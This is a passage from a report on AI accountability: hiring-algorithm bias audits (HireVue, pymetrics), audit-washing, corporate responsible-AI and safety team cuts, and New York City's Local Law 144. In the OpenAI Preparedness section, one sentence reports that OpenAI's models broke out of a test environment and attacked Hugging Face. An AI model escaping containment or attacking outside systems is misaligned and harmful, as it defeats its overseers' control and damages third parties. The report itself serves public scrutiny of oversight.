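In the same release, HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis, including analysis of facial movements, from new assessments in early 2020. Older models kept it until their annual review. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. In 2019 a HireVue executive had said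 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. Both statements may be true, since a feature can change a score without making it more accurate.

*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reproduces a *Fast Company* article in which Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the release gave the impression that ORCAA had cleared HireVue's assessments in general. The audit had not tested the products that drew most of the criticism, facial analysis and predictions of job performance. Engler could not quote the report to prove his point because HireVue made anyone who downloaded it promise not to share it.

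HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misdescribing the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, the company said that its release had named the specific use, that anyone could obtain the report, and that ORCAA itself had asked for a single case. The first point is correct, since a careful reader of the release would have learned that ORCAA examined one early-career assessment. But the word "representative" contradicts the auditors' own account and encourages readers to extend the finding to everything else HireVue sells, and Engler's criticism is right on that point. O'Neil, the person best placed to settle the question, declined to comment.

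### The pymetrics audit

A second hiring company, pymetrics, bought a very different kind of audit in the same year. Candidates played 12 short games based on psychological experiments, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's best current staff, usually 50 to 100 people. The company promised that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule. It tested each model on a separate group of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their sex and ethnicity, and discarded models that failed.

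In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how a team at Northeastern University checked that promise in the summer of 2020. The team asked whether the code calculated the impact ratio correctly, whether models used demographic data as an input, whether bad data or a careless employee could get a biased model past the test, and whether pymetrics's data cleaning could distort the result. They agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women, and they also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

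The team received source code, internal manuals and the working files of seven completed client projects, with full data for one. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics. In one test, they posed as a dishonest employer and submitted manipulated data about its staff, but they could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. However, nothing in the software prevented a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model anyway. Pymetrics guarded against this with a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the team judged reasonable.

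Missing data was another possible weakness. When players skipped games, pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The team found that rates of missing data differed significantly between some groups, so this method could have hidden a disparity. They re-ran the test with the gaps filled in several other ways, and the model still passed at the cutoffs pymetrics used. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, within the agreed limits.

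The team worried in advance that taking money would cast doubt on their findings, and that working for free would set a precedent only well-funded academics could follow. They settled on a grant from pymetrics to the university, paid in full before the company saw any results. The contract let pymetrics review drafts and gave it 30 days to fix any problem before the team discussed it publicly, but the team kept the final say over the text and the right to publish unfavorable findings. The lead auditor also promised not to work for a competitor. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson makes the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report available to anyone.

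| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a consultancy | Northeastern University researchers |
| Subject | One use of ready-made assessments | The promise that models meet the four-fifths rule |
| Evidence | Company documents and interviews | Source code, data, manuals and a live demonstration |
| Payment | Fee from the client | Grant to the university before delivery of findings |
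| Publication | Download after a promise not to share | Academic paper, with public contract and budget |

Both were second-party audits. In an open letter, academics criticised pymetrics for marketing its audit as third-party even though the company had paid for it and four pymetrics employees had co-authored the paper. The university team says those four did not write or alter the methods or results. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, said neither company's report was an audit, because no agreed standard existed.

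In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler found the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's and pointed out that the pymetrics auditors had other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on clients. Two cases can't establish that this explains the difference in thoroughness. The audits also had different aims. ORCAA talked to candidates' representatives and raised problems with accents, disability and short answers that the Northeastern team's tests of the four-fifths rule were not designed to find. Neither audit established whether the product picked good employees, the issue that decided *Griggs*.

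### Why few companies bought audits

Chowdhury estimated in early 2021 that only 10 to 20 reputable firms offered algorithm reviews. O'Neil told The Markup that she usually lost a sale because the client's lawyers feared the company would "have lost plausible deniability" if an audit uncovered a problem it couldn't fix.

The fear makes sense, even though ignorance is no defence under disparate-impact law. Engler notes that a rejected applicant can rarely prove a pattern without data on many other applicants, which the company holds. A written audit could give the applicant's lawyers that evidence. Suppose a vendor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an audit will find a gap the vendor can't close, and expects such a finding to add $2 million to its legal costs. Skipping the audit would then save the vendor an expected $400,000 in legal costs, as well as the fee.

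Concern for reputation could also discourage companies from checking their algorithms for bias. Amazon tested an experimental hiring tool, found that it was biased against women and abandoned it. After Reuters revealed this in 2018, many people remembered only that Amazon had built a sexist algorithm. Engler thought the company might have fared just as well in public opinion if it had never checked.

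Financial auditors have stronger reasons to be strict than algorithm auditors. Ernst & Young suffered badly after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, and investors can sue a financial auditor for negligence. There was no obvious way to catch an algorithm auditor who missed bias, because the harm is spread over many people who don't know about each other. An auditor who cleared a biased tool also would not normally share the client's liability.

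In early 2021, people from ORCAA, Parity and a third firm, bnh.ai, told VentureBeat that the law should require audits, at least for important decisions. They stood to gain from such a law, but bnh.ai's Patrick Hall could point to banking, where the Federal Reserve's guidance on managing model risk already led banks to have their statistical models checked. Most other companies had no similar guidance. A 2019 federal bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have required companies to assess their algorithms and correct bias, but it never came to a vote.

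### The 2022 field scan

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, was the first broad survey of algorithm auditing. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations in or close to the field, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the United States, so the survey's percentages describe a small and probably unrepresentative group.

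Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made toolkits they were asked about. Most checked accuracy and training data, but about half looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. But every auditor whom more than one respondent named as "best in class", including O'Neil, had published at least one audit.

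Auditors also had little power over what happened after an audit. Four in five had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% said clients would not commit to fixing problems by a set date. More than half of the contractors lacked access to data or technical details they needed, a problem no in-house auditor reported.

Of the respondents, 95% wanted compulsory audits, though they disagreed about whether these should cover every AI system or only high-stakes ones. They split nearly evenly on whether the law should define an audit in detail. O'Sullivan feared that a vague definition would attract a rush of disingenuous sellers, while O'Neil feared that a precise one would be too narrow.

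Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended that both the makers and the users of AI systems undergo independent audits against clear standards. They wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm is used to judge them, disclose the main audit findings, and take account of reports of real-world harm. These proposals had broad support. Auditors disagreed more about involving the people most at risk in the audit itself and about formally evaluating auditors, perhaps through accreditation. When respondents ranked regulatory priorities, 75 of them put accreditation last. Some may not have wanted to be evaluated themselves, but Costanza-Chock and colleagues also saw a risk that accreditation would exclude journalists and community groups.

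### Audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that falsely suggest a company obeys laws or norms, and so hide the problems they were meant to expose. Its main example is the civil-rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors, led by a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, published an 89-page report in 2020 in which they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all, and it was not obliged to adopt any.

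This audit is an awkward example of audit washing, since the client paid for it and got a harsh public verdict, but it does show that an honest audit can leave the client free to carry on. Privacy offers a better example of false assurance. The Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that settle privacy cases to hire outside assessors, and Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts ruled against it over its services. The government had required the outside assessment, but that alone didn't make it reliable.

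The case for client-paid audits is that they can find problems outsiders can't see. No journalist could have discovered how often HireVue's software set aside short answers, because only HireVue had the data. Jeremy Kahn, who covered the audit for *Fortune*, accepted that public relations may have been part of the motive but thought other companies should follow HireVue's example. Engler himself conceded that the audit may have improved the product. The evidence for any improvement is still mostly HireVue's own account, which ORCAA did not verify.

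The charge of audit-washing is strongest against what companies do with a report after they receive it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons from audits in other industries, warns that auditors can be compromised when clients select and pay them, and that clients can hide findings behind confidentiality agreements. The pymetrics contract dealt with much of this by fixing payment and publication rights in advance. An audit firm could use the same terms only if its clients accepted them. O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she couldn't demand disclosure, because clients "simply won't hire me".

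## 2017 to 2026: Responsible-AI teams inside companies and their cuts

Audit firms often lacked the data they needed, and clients could ignore their findings. Large technology companies also had their own responsible-AI teams, which could read code, attend design meetings and object to a product before its launch. But the company could reassign or dismiss team members at any time.

A team's powers depended on its place in the company. Google's Ethical AI team, which dates from 2017, was a research group that published papers and advised product teams. Microsoft's ethics and society team worked directly with the designers and engineers of particular products. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes a team of product advisers that Gennai set up in 2018 to check products against the company's AI principles. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is a central policy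 office that writes company-wide rules and runs reviews before release.

### Microsoft: one team cut, one office kept

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018, including fairness, but product teams often didn't know how to apply them. A former member of Microsoft's ethics and society team told Platformer that the team's job was to show them how, and to write rules where none existed (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might hurt people.

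In 2022 the team tested Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes.

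The same month, a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people, mostly through transfers. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He also told staff the team was "evolving" and that product teams would take over more of its work. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team on 6 March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people.

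Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. Later figures partly support this. The company's count of responsible-AI staff rose from 350 to 400 during 2023 (The Star, 2024), so the seven lost jobs were about 2% of the starting total. But just over half of the 400 did the work full-time, and the additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so some of the growth may have been a change of duties. The former employees' complaint was that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to turn its principles into product design, which a headcount doesn't measure.

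The Office's workload has since grown. Its Sensitive Uses programme reviews systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury or threaten human rights. A hiring algorithm could easily fall into the first category. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the programme has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, roughly twice the annual average for earlier years. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release in the same 12 months. These counts don't show how many launches a review stopped or changed.

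### Google: the researchers stay, their leaders go

Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team after two colleagues asked her to manage them. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, joined as co-leader in September 2018. Even inside Google, their access was limited. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether pedestrian-detection data from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, worked equally well for people of all skin tones. Google's lawyers told the researchers to speak to Waymo first, and months of meetings followed, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable. It later let the work proceed but kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish.

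Gebru's job at Google ended after a dispute over a paper on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors warned that such models learn prejudiced language from the internet and repeat it. In November 2020 a Google vice president told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru refused, set conditions, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them. On 2 December Google told her it had accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

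Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached the company too late for its usual review. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google didn't enforce the review deadline evenly. In February 2021 Google tried to steady its ethics and fairness teams by putting them under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) called the preceding period "months of chaos". The day after the reorganization, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had been forwarding old correspondence with Gebru about discrimination.

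In May 2021 Croak said Google would double the responsible-AI team she led, to 200 researchers (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). A year later Google would not say how many it had hired. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" (*One year after promising to double AI ethics team*, 2022). Croak said her teams were still growing, but no published count shows whether they doubled.

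Adding researchers would not necessarily have given the division more influence. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, told Tech Brew that no product group had to get an ethics review from the division. The researchers had to persuade product teams that ethics would improve the product, and a team that wasn't persuaded could launch anyway. YouTube and Safe Search were exceptions and did ask for reviews. Lemoine attributed this to the customer complaints they receive when something goes wrong.

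### Twitter, Meta and Twitch

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which Rumman Chowdhury led after leaving the audit firm Parity, studied the company's own algorithms and published some of the results. In 2021 the team found that Twitter's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped cropping automatically. The team also ran a public contest to find bias in the software. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and a week later laid off about half the workforce, including nearly all of Chowdhury's team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Former members replied that the company no longer had a way to check its algorithms internally.

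In September 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who advised product teams on possible harms. A spokesman said most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, although Meta did not guarantee them new jobs. In November 2023, Meta also split up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to generative-AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company said this would bring responsible development closer to its core products. Business Insider had reported earlier that layoffs had depleted the team, and that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could change anything.

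Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, cut its ethical-AI team in March 2023 while laying off more than 400 people. The Financial Times reported that Twitch made every team working on AI products responsible for bias in its own work. Twitch declined to comment. This resembles Montgomery's explanation at Microsoft. Giving the work to product teams can bring it closer to the people who write the code, but those teams also have to meet launch deadlines.

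| Team | Main role | Known size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | Research | About 100 in the wider group, 2021 | Both leaders out by February 2021; researchers kept |
| Meta Responsible Innovation | Product advice | About two dozen | Disbanded, September 2022 |
| Twitter machine-learning ethics | Research and product advice | Not published | Nearly all laid off, November 2022 |
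| Microsoft ethics and society | Product advice | About 30, then 7 | Eliminated, March 2023 |
| Twitch ethical AI | Product advice | Not published | Eliminated, March 2023 |
| Meta Responsible AI | Research and tools | Not published | Split up, November 2023 |
| Microsoft Office of Responsible AI | Company rules and reviews | Part of the 400 | Kept |

### Why the teams were weak

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) helps explain why these teams had so little power. Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues, including Chowdhury, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable for responsible AI, that managers made poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and that incentives discouraged the work. Companies mostly acted under outside pressure, such as bad press. Gebru described using such pressure at Google. When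 managers ignored her, she would publish a paper, and the outside attention sometimes led to changes inside the company.

Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They identified three obstacles. Companies organised work around product launches, so ethics staff struggled to get priority for anything that might delay one. Managers rewarded measurable results, but ethical harm is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships ethics staff relied on. As a result, staff, especially those from marginalised groups, took personal risks when they raised problems.

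When Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. A delay that reduced that gain by a tenth of a point would mean $200 million less revenue a year. An ethics team asking for a delay could rarely put a similar figure on the harm it hoped to prevent.

Both samples are small, and people who feel strongly about a problem may be more willing to discuss it. Some of the researchers had also done such work themselves, which probably helped them get candid answers but may have made them more sympathetic. More importantly for the question of which teams last, neither study compared teams that survived with teams that didn't. The interviews provide plausible reasons why teams are weak, but a weak team can last for years if nobody needs its budget for something else.

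### Which teams survive

One hypothesis is that companies cut teams that only give advice and keep offices that the law or the release process requires. Microsoft provides the best comparison because its ethics and society team and its Office of Responsible AI went through the same round of layoffs. The ethics and society team could make recommendations, while the Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules and reviewed sensitive cases.

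The Office's role in releases explains its survival in 2023 better than legal compliance does. Teams had been sending it sensitive cases since 2019, while the first obligations under the European Union's AI Act took effect only in February 2025. The Office also helps Microsoft sell. Nearly 30% of the cases in the latest year were custom systems for particular customers, who may want to know that someone has checked their system.

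The law has since given Microsoft another reason to keep the Office, because cutting it would now mean moving a good deal of legal work elsewhere. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists advising teams on legal and regulatory requirements among the Office's duties. To prepare for the AI Act's bans on uses such as social scoring, the company sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find systems that might break them, and changed its contracts with customers. By 2026 it had analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal standard.

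An office's survival may depend as much on powerful sponsors as on its formal duties. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Kevin Scott jointly lead the council that oversees the responsible-AI programme. When Montgomery shrank the ethics and society team, he cited pressure to ship from two executives, one of whom was Scott. One surviving office isn't enough to separate the effect of its duties from that of its backers.

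Other cases fit less well. Google kept its ethics researchers in 2021 even though no product group needed their approval, perhaps because dissolving the team after such a public dispute would have been embarrassing. Legal duties haven't always protected staff either. In October 2025 Meta laid off employees who checked products for privacy risks, work connected with its Federal Trade Commission settlement. It said automated checks could replace much of what they did. Meta had a legal duty to assess the risks, but it could change who or what assessed them.

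General layoffs explain part of the pattern. Twitter and Twitch were cutting staff of every sort. Microsoft's layoffs affected fewer than 5% of its employees but all seven remaining members of ethics and society. Companies usually lay people off by whole teams, so this difference doesn't by itself show that Microsoft singled the team out. Testing that would require a count of the other small advisory teams cut in the same round, which Microsoft hasn't published. But Meta disbanded Responsible Innovation two months before its first mass layoff, and Microsoft had moved most of ethics and society's staff before its own layoffs, so those two decisions need another explanation. On the recording, Montgomery attributed Microsoft's decision to the rush to ship OpenAI's models.

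News coverage also distorts the count. Microsoft's loss of seven people made headlines around the world, while its addition of 50 the same year appeared in brief reports on a company document. Newspapers are unlikely to report on a small advisory team that keeps its budget. The known cases are therefore good evidence that advisory teams are vulnerable, but they can't show how often companies cut these teams or whether companies cut compliance offices less often.

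### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, created teams to prevent a different kind of harm, from AI systems that might escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. Several of these teams have also been disbanded. In July 2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment, a team researching how to control systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research.

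OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish and that no leading company was ready. OpenAI moved the other members to different teams. In February 2026 it also dissolved Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist.

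None of these three teams decided whether a product could launch, so they fit the hypothesis. Unlike Twitter, OpenAI mostly reassigned people instead of laying them off. The company also grew from under 1,000 employees in 2023 to several thousand, and many teams form and dissolve in a company growing that fast. But Leike complained about a lack of resources, which closely matches what responsible-AI staff told Rakova and colleagues years earlier.

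OpenAI's Preparedness team is a better test of whether tying a team's work to model releases protects the team. It assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and designed ways to contain those risks. Under OpenAI's framework, the results affect what safeguards a model needs before release, so the team should have been safe if such work offers protection.

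Accounts differ on what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice president in July 2026 as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of that month, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its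 report.

The two sides largely agree about who now does the work but disagree over whether several specialists under one executive still amount to a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the assessments continue. The risk, according to Constantin, is that no single team considers all the dangers together. A model that is only moderately dangerous in each subject might be more dangerous when it combines them, for instance if it can both find a weakness in a laboratory's computers and understand the biological data held on them. Jain could still combine the findings, so much depends on how the specialists work together, which outsiders can't observe.

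The Preparedness case and Meta's privacy layoffs suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis. A legal duty or a release rule can keep a task going, but the company can still divide the staff who do it, automate their work or move them under a different executive.

### Other companies in 2026

In early September 2026, Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs. The move would put the team closer to the company's lobbying and public-policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

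The fear about access is reasonable by Google's own earlier standard. In 2024 the company moved its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Google has not said publicly how many of them are among the 90. The latest transfer was also part of a wider loss of independence at DeepMind. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's California headquarters, and one called the latest change a small step in a continuing trend. The responsibility team was therefore not the only group affected, and a transfer doesn't necessarily mean fewer staff or weaker tests.

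Anthropic, which presents itself as especially careful about safety, has had departures too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026 and warned of the risks. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic. These resignations are evidence of disagreement or frustration, not of a company cutting a team.

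It's hard to say whether the companies employ more people on these problems now than before the cuts, because each company counts its staff differently. Google said in 2021 that it had "hundreds" of people working on responsible AI, but the 90 people it moved in 2026 are one team and may be only part of the total. Microsoft's 400 included people who did the work part-time. In response to the Preparedness report, OpenAI named the new head of safety and listed the subjects her staff cover but gave no headcount. The White House accord calls for internal safety teams as well as outside auditors, but a company could meet such a demand with a few specialists or with hundreds.

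The staff's work has changed more clearly. Microsoft recently added internal tests covering biology research, AI agents that act on a user's behalf, AI companionship, hazardous content, models that don't comply with instructions or rules, and the fair representation of people. In 2025, its specialist testers carried out more than 100 exercises in which they attacked the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Over the latest year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms that do this kind of testing. Fairness is still one of Microsoft's listed principles, but it is now one subject among many in a programme that also covers cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control over AI systems.

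## 2021 to 2026: New York City requires bias audits

Technology companies could cut their ethics staff, and employers could turn auditors away, because hardly any law required them to check algorithms for bias. The New York City Council passed such a law for hiring, Local Law 144, on 10 November 2021, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of draft rules and two delays. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and write that such a requirement creates a market for auditors, as similar rules did in accounting and pollution control. The law is the clearest available test of whether requiring audits creates a market, because few companies had bought them voluntarily.

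### Which tools and which auditors

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated employment decision tools, which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, categorize or make recommendations about job applicants or candidates for promotion. If a job has some connection to an office in the city, an employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year.

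The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer combines a software score with a résumé review and an interview. If the score has 40% of the weight and the other two have 30% each, the law applies. If all three have equal weight, the law doesn't apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other two, even though the score can still determine who gets the job. Software that searches a résumé database for people to invite is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

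An auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license or approve auditors, and its rules let clients choose and pay them, so these are second-party audits. The employer must make sure an audit takes place, but the vendor may commission it, and several employers can share the same audit.

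### What the auditor has to calculate

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor must count applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require checks for age or disability bias.

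For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 men and 240 women are above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women, the selection rates are 14% and 6% and the ratio is 0.43, which the audit doesn't have to report.

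The employer must post a summary of the audit on the careers section of its website, with its date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. A general notice on the website is enough. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though they note that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting.

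Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. The city's guidance confirms that the law requires no action on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one example in the rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a scoring rate of 75% for Hispanic men and 25% for Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and continue to use the tool.

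The rules also don't specify what must be audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or some part of it. Galdón-Clavell argues that the narrowest option would have cleared Barcelona's employment service. Her wider audit found persistent salary gaps within 15 of 20 sectors.

### How pooled data can hide a problem

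Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, two employers have opposite problems:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Men's rate | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 20% | 0.50 (against women) |
| Employer B | 40 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 10% | 15% | 0.67 (against men) |
| Pooled | 80 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 16% | 16% | 1.00 |

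Both employers fail the four-fifths rule, and chance is unlikely to explain either gap (z is 3.1 for A and 2.1 for B), but the pooled audit shows no gap. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at neither employer. For example, one employer might select half of its applicants and the other a tenth, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women.

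An employer may rely on pooled data if it has never used the tool before or if it has given the auditor data from its own use. In the second case, it may publish the pooled result even if it has enough data for its own audit. One example in the rules is an employer with three years of statistically adequate records. The employers in the pool don't have to be hiring for the same type of job. Employer A could therefore contribute its records and lawfully publish a ratio of 1.00.

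Real data from pymetrics, the hiring-game maker that paid for an audit in 2020, showed something similar. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto their research. Across all positions, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio was above 0.80 for every other racial group too.

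US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6% had an impact ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap. Some positions would fail by chance in so many tests, but the share was still 10.6% after correcting for this. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Bana compares this to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantages it for finance jobs, so the average looks balanced (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

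These records predate enforcement of the New York law, and only 40% of applicants gave their race, but they still cast doubt on how much the earlier audit could establish. The test that the Northeastern University team checked used past players, who may have been quite different from the people who later applied for a particular job. This may be one reason models that passed in advance had adverse impact in use.

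### Few employers published anything

Fleischer-Black reports in *NYC AI Audit Law* that an early search by the Cybersecurity Law Report, with tips from lawyers and auditors, found published audit results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

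The other 95% may or may not have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It might have sent notices by email, or posted its audit somewhere the students didn't find it. It might also have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and kept a bad result private. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

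Employers also had a legal reason not to publish their results. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue, and no federal agency had promised to protect employers that published one. A discrimination case could cost much more than the city's fines. Bana told Dunham that the employer, not the vendor, is legally exposed, though a federal judge has ruled that the software company Workday can also count as an employer. Employers therefore still feared creating evidence after the city required audits, the same fear that O'Neil said had cost her sales of voluntary audits.

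*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete search for audit reports. By early November 2024, the search had found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. The organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are violating the law.

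The search took hundreds of hours over 18 months. The city keeps no central collection of audit reports, and employers post them on careers pages, in privacy policies and elsewhere. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy.

### What the published audits contain

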